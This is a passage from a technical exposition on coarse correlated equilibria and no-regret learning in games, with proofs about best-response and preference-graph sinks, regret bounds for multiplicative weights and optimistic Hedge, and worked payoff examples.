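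The proof of part 1 uses a version of matching pennies with a safe option in which the safe action earns $1-\varepsilon$ against either of the other two. The best-response sink has four profiles, and at each of them one player earns 1 and the other 0. Suppose some CCE has these four profiles as its support. Each player must earn at least $1-\varepsilon$ on average, because always playing safe would earn that much. Their average payoffs sum to 1, so $1 \ge 2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is false when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

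Yan and colleagues allow any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, but the contradiction follows only if $\varepsilon < 1/2$. If the safe action earns 1/2 or less, equal probabilities on the four profiles form a CCE. But the argument also proves more than the proposition states, because it doesn't use the assumption that all four probabilities are positive. It therefore rules out every CCE whose support lies inside the sink, not just those whose support equals it.

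Part 2 reduces the game to two actions per player, the safe one and one other, and sets the safe payoff to 2/3. The row player always plays safe, and the column player plays safe with probability 2/5. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium and therefore a CCE. It puts positive probability on two profiles, but the only sink is the profile in which the row player plays safe and the column player doesn't.

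This example depends on a tie. The column player mixes, so both column actions must give that player the same payoff against the row player's safe action, and the best-response graph has no arc between tied profiles. If ties counted as arcs, play could move from the sink to the tied profile and return by strict improvements through the other two. All four profiles would then form one sink containing the CCE. The traffic light is a more robust example of part 2 because it averages two strict equilibria, each of which is a separate sink whether or not ties count as arcs.

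Part 3 uses ordinary matching pennies. Its four profiles form a sink, and the uniform distribution over them is a CCE. Yan and colleagues describe the pure equilibrium here as a proper subset of the intersection of the two sets, which is confusing because matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. The example shows that a sink can be the support of a CCE without containing a pure equilibrium.

They concluded that algorithms for finding CCEs can't be used directly to find good sinks, and designed a different training procedure. It usually trains one randomly chosen agent to a best response while the others stay fixed, but occasionally explores by trying random policies. How often it explores depends on the payoffs of the profiles in its memory. In the long run, the procedure spends almost all its time on top-scoring profiles if the top-scoring sink is unique, its lead over the next one has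 a known lower bound, and exploration is rare enough.

### The safe-option game in numbers

In the version of the game from the section on sinks, the safe action S earns 0.8 against H or T and 0 against S. Here are the gains from always playing S at two neighbouring profiles of the best-response sink:

| Fixed deviation | Gain at (H,H) | Gain at (H,T) |
|---|---|---|
| Row player always plays S | −0.2 | 0.8 |
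| Column player always plays S | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The other two profiles give the same numbers. At least one player therefore gains 0.3 or more by committing to S, whatever the probabilities, so no CCE has its support inside the best-response sink. Equal probabilities come as close to a CCE as possible, since each player then earns 0.5 and would gain exactly 0.3.

When both players count equally, the cycle-based score from the earlier section gives 1/2 to each of these four profiles and 0 to all the others. The policy ranking therefore puts first the profiles that two no-regret players could not keep to.

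The preference graph has a larger sink, with four more profiles in which exactly one player uses S. Put probability 1/4 on each of these four: (H,S), (T,S), (S,H) and (S,T). A player earns 1 when the opponent plays safe and 0.8 when playing safe alone, for an average of 0.9. A player who commits to a fixed action faces an opponent who plays S half the time and H and T a quarter of the time each:

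| Fixed action | Against H | Against T | Against S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| T | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Some entries have two values because the row player wants to match and the column player wants to differ. No fixed action earns more than 0.75, so this is a CCE with a margin of 0.15. It is also a correlated equilibrium. A player told S knows that the opponent plays H or T with equal probability, so S earns 0.8 and switching earns 0.5. A player told H or T knows that the opponent plays S and already earns 1.

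A CCE can also use the four H and T profiles, up to a point. Let $q$ be their total probability, and leave the rest to the profiles with exactly one S. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 at the former and 1.8 at the latter, so their average total is $1.8 - 0.8q$. If each player's result from always playing S is added up in the same way, the total is $0.8(1+q)$. A CCE therefore needs

$$1.8 - 0.8q \ge 0.8(1+q), \quad \text{or} \quad q \le 5/8.$$

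Spreading $q=5/8$ evenly over the first four profiles and the remaining $3/8$ evenly over the others reaches the limit. Putting probability on (S,S) as well only lowers the limit. The best-response sink therefore has probability at most $5/8$ in every CCE of this game.

### Closed sets always support a CCE

Every sink of the preference graph supports a CCE, as the larger sink does, because sinks are closed under better replies. For any nonempty set $C$ of profiles that is closed under better replies, some CCE has its support inside $C$.

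Biggar and Shames left the general relationship between sinks and CCEs open. The proof below adapts a method from Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of correlated equilibria* (1989) and does not come from a published statement about sinks.

Suppose that no CCE has its support in $C$. By the duality result from the section on computing CCEs, there are weights $y_{i,b} \ge 0$ on the fixed deviations for which the weighted gain is positive at every profile in $C$:

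$$\sum_{i,b} y_{i,b}\, g_{i,b}(a) > 0 \quad \text{for every } a \in C,$$

where $g_{i,b}(a) = u_i(b,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)$ as before. If some weights are zero, raise all of them slightly. There are finitely many profiles in $C$, so a small enough increase keeps every one of these sums positive.

Now turn each player's weights into a mixed strategy. Let $Y_i$ be the sum of player $i$'s weights and let $x_i(b) = y_{i,b}/Y_i$. If the players drew their actions independently from these strategies, profile $a$ would have probability

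$$\pi(a) = x_1(a_1)\, x_2(a_2) \cdots x_n(a_n),$$

which is positive because all the weights are. Multiply the weighted gain at each profile of $C$ by $\pi(a)$ and add up the results. The sum must be positive. It consists of terms of the form

$$\pi(a)\, y_{i,b}\, g_{i,b}(a) = Y_i \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} x_j(a_j)\Big)\, x_i(a_i)\, x_i(b)\, \big[u_i(b,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

Each term belongs to a one-player change, from $a$ to $(b,a_{-i})$. There are two cases:

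- If the new profile is also in $C$, the sum includes a term for the reverse change. Reversing the change swaps $a_i$ and $b$. The factors in front of the bracket stay the same and the bracket changes sign, so the two terms cancel.
- If the new profile is outside $C$, the change is not profitable, because $C$ is closed. The bracket is at most zero, and so is the term.

The whole sum is therefore at most zero, which contradicts the fact that it is positive. So some CCE has its support in $C$.

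The proof uses closure only in the second case, where ties do not invalidate the argument. The result therefore holds for any set that no strict improvement leaves, even if a tie leads out of it. This includes the sinks of the preference graph, whether or not ties count as arcs.

If $C$ is the set of all profiles, no player's change of strategy leads outside it, so every term cancels and the proof becomes the existence proof from the section on computing CCEs. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) presents that proof as a simplification of Hart and Schmeidler's original argument about correlated equilibria.

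The result also implies that a game with $k$ sinks has at least $k$ different CCEs, one inside each sink, because two different sinks never share a profile. A game with a unique CCE therefore has exactly one sink. The converse is false, since the four-action game in the previous section has one sink and many CCEs.

For some sinks, learning gives another proof that the sink supports a CCE. The replicator dynamic, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, is a no-regret rule. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that when a sink is a single cycle, the dynamic converges to it from every nearby starting point. As play converges, the probability of profiles outside the cycle goes to zero and each player's average regret falls to zero or below, so the long-run averages of play are CCEs on the cycle. This argument doesn't work for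 every closed set, since Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game in which learning drifts away from one. The duality proof covers that set too, because it doesn't depend on how play evolves.

### The same result for correlated equilibrium

Every nonempty closed set also supports a correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger result. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010) describes Hart and Schmeidler's method as a zero-sum game in which a mediator picks a profile and an opponent picks a deviation. The value of this game is zero, and the mediator's optimal strategies are the correlated equilibria. The result extends to $C$ if the mediator can still achieve zero using only profiles in $C$.

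A deviation now replaces one particular recommendation $c$ with another action $b$, and has a weight $y_i(c,b)$. The pairs in the earlier proof no longer cancel, because replacing $c$ with $b$ may have a different weight from replacing $b$ with $c$. The remedy is to choose each player's mixed strategy so that the total flow into every action equals the total flow out of it:

$$\sum_b x_i(c)\, y_i(c,b) = \sum_b x_i(b)\, y_i(b,c) \quad \text{for every action } c.$$

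Such a strategy is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process that moves between the actions at rates given by the weights. It always exists, and it gives every action positive probability if all the weights are positive. *Properties and applications of dual reduction* (2008) points out that the minimax theorem also implies its existence, so the argument still relies only on linear duality.

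Fix the other players' actions, and let $K$ be the set of player $i$'s actions that keep the profile in $C$. Let $m$ be the lowest payoff of any action in $K$. Because $C$ is closed, no action outside $K$ earns more than $m$. Raise the payoffs of all actions outside $K$ to exactly $m$, which can only increase the gains from leaving $K$. Since the flows balance, the flow-weighted gains from all replacements sum to zero. Replacements that start outside $K$ now have gains of at least zero, so the weighted gains from those that start inside $K$ sum to at most zero. Summing over all players and all actions of the others gives the same contradiction as before.

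If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium must therefore lie inside every closed set. Babichenko and colleagues cite a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only correlated equilibrium is uniform over all $m^2$ profiles, so the only sink of its preference graph must be the entire game.

### Why the proof fails for best-response sinks

In a best-response sink, a player may have a profitable move that leaves the sink, as long as an even better move stays inside. The proof requires that no move out of the sink is profitable. At (H,H) in matching pennies with a safe option, the column player gains 1 by moving to T, which stays in the sink, and 0.8 by moving to S, which leaves it. The term for the move to S is positive, so the sum is not guaranteed to be at most zero.

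S is never the best move at any profile, but it is a good move at every profile where the player is losing, so it is attractive as a fixed commitment. This is also why the best-response cycle in the Inner Diamond supports no CCE.

A published example appears in Viossat (2008), in *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria*. It adds a fourth action, called Wait here, to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which losing costs more than winning pays. With both of the game's parameters set to 0.1, the row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's follow by symmetry:

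| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Paper | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Wait | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

(Wait, Wait) is a strict equilibrium, and Viossat proves that it is the only correlated equilibrium. The best-response graph has a second sink, the familiar cycle of six profiles with a winner and a loser. The payoffs at each of these profiles add up to −0.9. A player who committed to Wait would earn −0.2 against any of the other three actions, so the two players' payoffs from committing add up to −0.4. This is 0.5 more than their total on the cycle, so at least one of them would gain 0.25 or more by committing, and the cycle supports no CCE. The cycle is not a sink in the preference graph, because the loser can improve from −1 to −0.2 by switching to Wait, and the opponent then gains by switching to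 Wait too. Viossat was studying learning dynamics, and under several of them play can still follow the cycle and stop using Wait.

If every player has only two actions, any strict improvement is a best response, so best-response sinks are closed and always support a CCE. A best-response sink can also support a CCE without being closed. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the six profiles without ties form a best-response sink, but it isn't closed because a loser can improve by switching to a tie. The uniform distribution over these six profiles is still a CCE, because each player earns 0 and would also earn 0 by switching to any fixed action.

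The first step in testing a given set of profiles is to check whether any profitable one-player change leaves it. If none does, some CCE has its support inside the set. If one does, the support test from the section on computing CCEs determines whether such a CCE exists. The linear programme is still useful for a preference-graph sink, because the existence proof doesn't give the CCE's probabilities.

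### A CCE may not use the whole sink

Part 1 of Yan and colleagues' proposition is about a CCE whose support equals the sink. In this stricter sense, preference-graph sinks can fail as well. The two-by-three game from the section on sinks is an example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

All six profiles form a single sink, although Right is strictly dominated. That alone doesn't rule Right out of a CCE. To see that no CCE uses it, give weight 2 to the row player's commitment to Top, and weight 1 each to the commitments to Bottom, Left and Middle. The weighted gains are:

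| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At (Top, Right), for example, committing to Bottom loses 1, committing to Left gains 2 and committing to Middle gains 1, for a total gain of 2. In a CCE no commitment is profitable on average, so the average weighted gain can't be positive, which means the probability of Right must be zero.

The remaining two-by-two game has a unique CCE, which gives probability 1/3 each to (Top, Left) and (Top, Middle) and 1/6 each to (Bottom, Left) and (Bottom, Middle). Its support is the best-response sink. The smaller graph describes the CCE better in this game, but in matching pennies with a safe option its sink leaves out profiles in the support of every CCE.

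To test whether a set $C$ of profiles is the support of some CCE, we can add an unknown $t$ to the linear programme, require $p(a) \ge t$ for every $a$ in $C$ and $p(a)=0$ elsewhere, and maximise $t$. The maximum is positive exactly when such a CCE exists. It is 0 in the two-by-three game and 1/8 in the eight-profile sink of the safe-option game, because equal probabilities on all eight profiles form a CCE there.

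### CCEs outside the sinks

The theorem guarantees that a sink contains some CCE, but not every CCE lies within a single sink. Any average of CCEs is a CCE, so a game with two sinks has CCEs that put probability on both, and the traffic light is the simplest example. A CCE can also put some probability outside the sinks, as it does when the drivers crash with probability 1/11.

A CCE can even put zero probability on every sink equilibrium. In Viossat's game with the payoffs above, suppose a mediator picks (Rock, Rock), (Paper, Paper) or (Scissors, Scissors) with equal probability. Each player earns 0. Committing to one of these three actions would earn $(0 + 0.1 - 1)/3 = -0.3$, and committing to Wait would earn −0.2, so this is a CCE with a margin of 0.2. None of the three ties belongs to a sink in either graph. The players accept the arrangement because it protects them from losing, which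 has a payoff of −1.

The four-action game in the previous section and the congestion game of Piliouras and colleagues behave the same way. In the congestion game, the mediator makes both drivers pay a useless charge. The game's sinks are the two arrangements in which the drivers use different roads and pay no charge, and the CCE gives probability zero to both.

Even if a long record of play is approximately a CCE, the players may have spent no time in a sink, so a prediction that play will end in one needs more support than the CCE condition. If there are other reasons to expect play to stay in a sink, the linear programme restricted to that sink gives the range of payoffs and frequencies compatible with no regret.

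### Random walks compared with CCEs

A random walk on a sink also assigns probabilities to its profiles, and these sometimes form a CCE. In rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, for example, the long-run share of each profile on the six-profile cycle is 1/6, and this distribution is a CCE with a margin of 1/2.

In matching pennies with a safe option, the result depends on how the walk chooses its moves:

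| Moves in the walk | Share of the four H and T profiles | Average payoff | Best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 1 | 0.5 | S earns 0.8 |
| Strict improvements, in proportion to the gain | 9/13 | 0.623 | S earns 0.677 |
| Strict improvements, all equally likely | 2/3 | 0.633 | S earns 0.667 |
| Strict improvements and ties, all equally likely | 1/2 | 0.7 | H or T earns 0.625 |

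If all strict improvements are equally likely, the walk spends 2/3 of its time at the H and T profiles, where a player earns 0.5 on average, and 1/3 at the profiles with exactly one S, where the average is 0.9. A player therefore earns $1/3 + 0.3 = 0.633$ overall. The opponent plays S a sixth of the time, so always playing S would earn more, $0.8 \times 5/6 = 0.667$. The walk's long-run distribution is therefore not a CCE, although the sink supports one. Its weight of 2/3 on the H and T profiles is slightly above the limit of 5/8.

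Counting ties as allowed moves happens to fix the problem here. A player facing S can switch between H and T with no change in payoff, so the walk spends more time at the profiles with one S. It then visits all eight profiles equally often, and the uniform distribution over them is a CCE.

Other games can't be repaired this way. Change matching pennies so that the row player earns 3 for matching on H and 1 for matching on T, while the column player still earns 1 whenever the actions differ:

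| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| H | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| T | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The four profiles form a cycle, and each has only one outgoing arc. Every walk on the graph therefore visits each profile a quarter of the time, whether it uses best responses or weights moves by their gains. The row player earns 1 on average but would earn 1.5 by always playing H.

The CCE here is unique, and the payoffs determine it. Both players have two actions, so the CCE must satisfy the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. For the two players and their two possible messages, these are

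$$3p(H,H) \ge p(H,T), \quad p(T,T) \ge 3p(T,H), \quad p(T,H) \ge p(H,H), \quad p(H,T) \ge p(T,T).$$

Following them round the cycle gives

$$3p(H,H) \ge p(H,T) \ge p(T,T) \ge 3p(T,H) \ge 3p(H,H),$$

so all of these quantities are equal. The two profiles in which the column player uses H have probability 1/8 each, and the other two have probability 3/8 each. The column player has to use H less often because the row player's prize for matching it is larger. A walk along the arcs can't make this adjustment, since raising the prize from 1 to 3 changes neither the arcs nor the order in which play follows them.

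## What no-regret learning guarantees about average play

A random walk on the preference graph does not depend on how much each player has earned so far. No-regret learners keep track of these earnings, which is enough to bring their average play close to the set of CCEs in any finite game.

Suppose that after $T$ rounds every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each profile the share of rounds in which it occurred. For any player $i$ and action $b$, grouping the rounds by profile gives

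$$\sum_a p(a)\big[u_i(b,a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_i(b,a^t_{-i}) - u_i(a^t)\big] \le R_i^T \le \varepsilon.$$

No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action, so $p$ is an $\varepsilon$-CCE. *The concentration game* (2026) states this result and its counterpart for swap regret, which gives an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out that the quality of the approximation depends on the player with the most regret.

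If regret vanishes as $T$ grows, the empirical distribution approaches the set of CCEs, but it may never settle on one of them. Suppose the two drivers at the traffic light play (Stop, Go) for one round, (Go, Stop) for two, (Stop, Go) for four, and so on, doubling the length each time. Every round is a pure equilibrium, so neither driver ever has positive regret. But the share of rounds spent at (Go, Stop) keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

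### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret rule is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player does the following:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find out what each action would have earned against the others' choices.
4. Multiply each action's weight by $(1+\eta)^{u}$, where $u$ is what it would have earned, and return to step 2.

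The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In matching pennies without the safe option, suppose the row player uses $\eta = 1$ and the column player plays H twice and then T twice. A winning action's weight doubles:

| Round | Column player | Weights of H and T | Probability of H | Row player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | H | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | T | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
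| 4 | T | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The expected payoffs add up to 1.7. Either fixed action would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3 in total, or 0.075 per round.

The regret bound follows from comparing the total weight with the weight of the best action. Let $G$ be the player's total expected payoff over $T$ rounds, let $B$ be the total payoff of the best fixed action, and let $k$ be the number of actions. Since $(1+\eta)^u \le 1+\eta u$ when $u$ is between 0 and 1, a round in which the player expects to earn $v$ multiplies the total weight by at most $1+\eta v \le e^{\eta v}$. The final total is therefore at most $k e^{\eta G}$. It is also at least $(1+\eta)^B$, the final weight of the best action. Taking logarithms gives

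$$G \ge \frac{\ln(1+\eta)}{\eta}\,B - \frac{\ln k}{\eta} \ge (1-\eta)B - \frac{\ln k}{\eta}.$$

Since $B$ is at most $T$, the total regret is at most $\eta T + (\ln k)/\eta$. A small learning rate reduces the first term and a large one reduces the second. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ balances them and gives the bound that Hartline states for the average regret:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

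If every player has 100 actions, about 1,850 rounds are enough to guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.1. With a million actions each, three times as many rounds are enough.

A learning rule must randomise to guarantee no regret. In matching pennies, an opponent can predict every choice of a deterministic rule and win every round, even though one of the player's two fixed actions would have won at least half of them. A player who always picks the action with the best record so far, which is the one-player version of fictitious play, can be beaten this way.

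Step 3 assumes that players learn what their other actions would have earned. A player who sees only the payoff of the action they chose can estimate every action's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action, and recording 0 for the others. For example, an action that earns 0.5 and is chosen with probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The player must also try every action occasionally, or the estimates become too erratic. Hartline cites a bound of $2.63\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$ for a rule of this kind. With 100 actions, this bound gives the guarantee of 0.1 after about 320,000 rounds.

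### Faster rates when everyone learns

No rule can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents. But when all players use learning rules that change their strategies gradually, each player's payoffs are partly predictable. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the latest round's payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round's payoffs.

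Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, list the progress on rules of this kind. These are the bounds on each player's total regret when all players use the same rule:

| Year | Growth with the number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $T^{1/4}$ |
| 2020 | $T^{1/6}$, for two players |
| 2021 | $\log^4 T$ |
| 2022 | $\log T$ |
| 2026 | none |

The 2015 analysis already bounded the sum of the players' regrets by a constant. But this isn't enough for a CCE, because one player's regret of −100 can cancel another's regret of 100. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) proposes that players lower their learning rates when their regret becomes very negative. Such players have already done much better than any fixed action would have, so they can learn more slowly, which makes the game more predictable for everyone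 else.

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) was among the first papers to remove the dependence on $T$ from the regret bound. Its learning rule forecasts payoffs from a series of moving averages instead of just the latest round. For $n$ players with at most $d$ actions each, the bound is of order $n^{21}\log^4 d$. Within months, *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) reduced this to order $\sqrt n \log d$.

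Ha and Luo match that bound with a small change to Optimistic Hedge. With a fixed learning rate, total regret under Optimistic Hedge also eventually stops growing, but in some games with three or more players it first reaches a level exponential in $nd$. In Ha and Luo's variant, each player lowers its learning rate as a smoothed version of its regret moves away from zero. When all players use this variant, each player's total regret is at most $5120\sqrt n \log d$, however long they play. If the other players do something else, a player's total regret is still of order $\sqrt{T \log d}$.

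If total regret is bounded by a constant, average play is an $\varepsilon$-CCE with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/T$, but the constant can be large. For two players with three actions each, Ha and Luo's bound is about 8,000, so it improves on the simple bound for multiplicative weights only after about 14 million rounds. Actual regret may be far below either bound. The fast rates apply to the average of the players' mixed strategies, while the actions they draw add random fluctuations that shrink only at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$.

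### Every CCE is a possible outcome

The regret theorem has a converse. Monnot and Piliouras (2017), in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, prove that for every CCE with rational probabilities, some no-regret rules lead the players to exactly that CCE. Each player's rule is as follows:

1. Write the CCE as a list of $K$ profiles, each appearing in proportion to its probability.
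2. Play your own part of the list, starting again when it ends.
3. If another player ever departs from the list, switch permanently to a standard no-regret rule such as multiplicative weights.

For the two-profile CCE of rock-paper-scissors with punished ties, the list is (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors). If both players use the rule, they alternate between these profiles forever.

The rule has no regret against any opponent. Over each complete pass through the list, regret is at most zero because the distribution is a CCE. An unfinished pass adds regret from at most $K$ rounds. After a departure, the standard rule limits the regret from the remaining rounds to order $\sqrt T$. No fixed action can do better over the whole period than the best fixed action for each part, so the total regret is at most the sum of these amounts.

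In the version of Piliouras and colleagues, players don't need to watch each other's actions or know each other's payoffs. Each player stores what each of their own actions should earn at each point in the list, and switches if the payoffs they observe are different. A departure that doesn't change these payoffs doesn't change the player's regret either, so the player doesn't need to detect it.

The long-run averages that no-regret play can approach are therefore exactly the CCEs, so the no-regret property alone can't rule out any CCE. If a CCE has irrational probabilities, play can approximate them as closely as one likes.

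No-regret learning doesn't prevent players from reaching a Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras design a rule that has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ against any opponents and converges to an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it. The players try every profile, use their actions to encode and share their payoffs, compute an equilibrium and then play it. As they play, they test whether each player's action frequencies match the equilibrium, using longer blocks of rounds and smaller tolerances over time. If a test fails, they switch to ordinary no-regret play for a period. A player who follows the rule fails only a finite number of tests, but the procedure can take exponentially long.

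In some games the set of CCEs is small, so the theorem tightly constrains average play. Monnot and Piliouras show this for congestion games with many small drivers. If each driver controls at most a share $s$ of the traffic, every CCE gives probability $1-O(s^{1/4})$ to outcomes in which at most a fraction $O(s^{1/8})$ of the drivers could gain $\Omega(s^{1/8})$ by changing route. The guarantee improves slowly as $s$ shrinks, since $s^{1/8}$ is still 0.1 when $s$ is $10^{-8}$.

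### Dominated actions in every round

Some CCEs use only strictly dominated actions, and no-regret play can converge to them. Theorem 9 of Piliouras and colleagues states that in some congestion games and valid-utility games, every player can use a strictly dominated action in every round while average play converges to a CCE at rate $1/T$.

Suppose the useless charge in their congestion game is 0.25, and the two drivers take different roads, swap roads every round and always pay the charge. Each driver's cost is 1.25 per round. Keeping to one road without paying the charge would cost about 1.5 on average, so each driver's regret is negative from the second round on. Yet each could save 0.25 per round by following the same schedule without paying the charge. External regret doesn't count this saving because it compares a driver's play only with repeating a single action, and the driver would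 still be alternating between two.

The drivers behave this way only because somebody gave them the schedule. Piliouras and colleagues describe the algorithms in the theorem as "adversarially selected". The theorem shows that a proof of no regret, even at the fastest rate, isn't evidence of sensible play. It leaves open whether multiplicative weights or gradient methods would play like this, but more is known about those methods.

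### Learners that follow average payoffs

A learning rule is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. In Hartline's definition, the rule plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ if that action has done worse than the best one by more than $\gamma$ per round on average. Multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate is mean-based.

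A mean-based player, who looks only at average payoffs, could not follow the schedule for rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays Paper and Scissors equally often, Rock has the best average payoff, so a mean-based player would almost always play it. A player following the schedule earns just as much by playing Scissors and Paper at the right times.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if mean-based players converge to a distribution, it must be a co-undominated CCE. This is a CCE in which no action in use is weakly dominated when the opponents are limited to the actions they use. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. The result holds because, once play has converged, each action's average past payoff is close to what it earns against the opponents' overall frequencies of play. If $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as play goes on, players keep using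 only best replies to those frequencies. With two players, the frequencies then form a Nash equilibrium, even if the players' choices are still correlated.

If two mean-based bidders in a first-price auction converge, the one with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the lower bidder's value. Mean-based bidders cannot converge to the CCE in which both bids are always equal, at 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. Against the bid frequencies in that CCE, a bid of 0 earns 0.125 on average, while a bid just above 0.46 earns about 0.27, so the bidders would soon stop bidding 0.

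In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bid, the restriction is less helpful. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. But in a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, two players using multiplicative weights produced an average price of about 0.27, instead of the 0.5 that truthful bids would give. The high bidder's bids were spread between 0.5 and 1 and always won, so the low bidder earned nothing with any bid and had no reason to keep bidding 0.5.

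All of this assumes that play converges to one distribution. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative weights doesn't need this assumption in first-price auctions, but in other games the empirical distribution of play may never converge. The restriction to mean-based rules also excludes some common ones. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) note in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* that projected gradient ascent is not mean-based, and neither is Hedge with learning rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$.

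### Gradient methods

In projected gradient ascent, a player adds a small multiple of each action's payoff to its probability, then moves to the nearest valid mixed strategy. This is a no-regret rule if the step sizes shrink suitably. Ahunbay and Bichler show that its average play also resists two kinds of deviation that mix up the player's actions:

- Pick a set of actions. Whenever the player would use one of them, use a random action from outside the set instead.
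- Arrange some actions in a circle. Whenever the player would use one of them, use one of its two neighbours instead, with equal probability.

The distributions that pass all these tests are the semicoarse correlated equilibria. If the set in the first test contains every action except one, the test checks the ordinary deviation of committing to that one action, so every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE. A circle of two actions gives the exchange test described earlier. The two-profile CCE in rock-paper-scissors with punished ties fails this test, because exchanging Paper and Rock raises the player's payoff by 1 in half of the plays and never lowers it.

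The number of tests grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, but Ahunbay and Bichler find an equivalent linear programme of polynomial size. One can therefore still compute the best and worst semicoarse equilibria of a game given as a payoff table.

The semicoarse equilibrium has been used to explain why gradient methods so often find the Nash equilibrium in simulated markets that have many other CCEs. In the model, firms choose prices from an evenly spaced grid, and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, with ties split equally. Suppose that at least two firms share the lowest cost and that the profit from serving the whole market is a strictly concave function of the price. Then every semicoarse equilibrium puts probability only on pure Nash equilibria, in which at least two of these firms charge their cost or one grid step more. If the profit function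 is only weakly concave, the same result requires three lowest-cost firms.

With a weakly concave profit function and only two such firms, the answer depends on how the possible prices are spaced. Semicoarse equilibria can also change when a player gets a second copy of an existing action, even though this adds no new option. The learning rule adjusts the copy's probability separately, which changes the path of the gradient steps. The set of CCEs doesn't have this problem. Semicoarse equilibria also don't exclude all dominated actions, as the earlier example with an inferior version of action A showed.

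### Learning without swap regret

Players with low swap regret rarely use strictly dominated actions. Suppose one action is always worse than another by at least $\delta$. Switching to the better action would gain at least $\delta$ each time, so a player whose average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$ uses the worse one in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\delta$ of rounds. In the congestion game with a charge of 0.25, drivers with an average swap regret of 0.01 pay the charge at most 4% of the time.

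Hartline presents a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret rule into one without swap regret:

1. Run a separate copy of the rule for each of the $k$ actions. Each copy recommends a mixed strategy.
2. Find probabilities for the actions with the following property: picking a copy with these probabilities and following its recommendation leads to each action with the same probabilities.
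3. Draw an action from these probabilities.
4. Report the payoffs to each copy, multiplied by the probability of that copy's action.

Each copy of the learning algorithm covers the rounds in which the player uses its action. Because the copy has low regret, the player would have gained little by replacing that action with any other single action in those rounds. Summing these gains over all the copies bounds the swap regret. With multiplicative weights, the average swap regret over $T$ rounds with $k$ actions is at most $2\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$. For 100 actions, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 184,000 rounds, 100 times as many as for external regret.

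Average play also converges faster to the correlated equilibria if every player uses a suitable learning rule. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) cites a total swap regret of order $n m^{5/2}\log T$ for $n$ players with $m$ actions each, which gives a convergence rate of $(\log T)/T$.

Swap regret also protects a player from opponents who are not learning. Hartline gives an example in which an opponent exploits a mean-based learner. In this version of it, the row player is the opponent and the column player is the learner:

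| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. At first the learner plays Left, whose total payoff grows to 100 more than Right's. Down erases this lead in 100 rounds, and the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total after the first half is −1,000 and catches up with Right's only at the end. The row player earns 2 in each of the last 900 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. A row player who announced a fixed mixed strategy to a best-responding opponent would earn at most 0.

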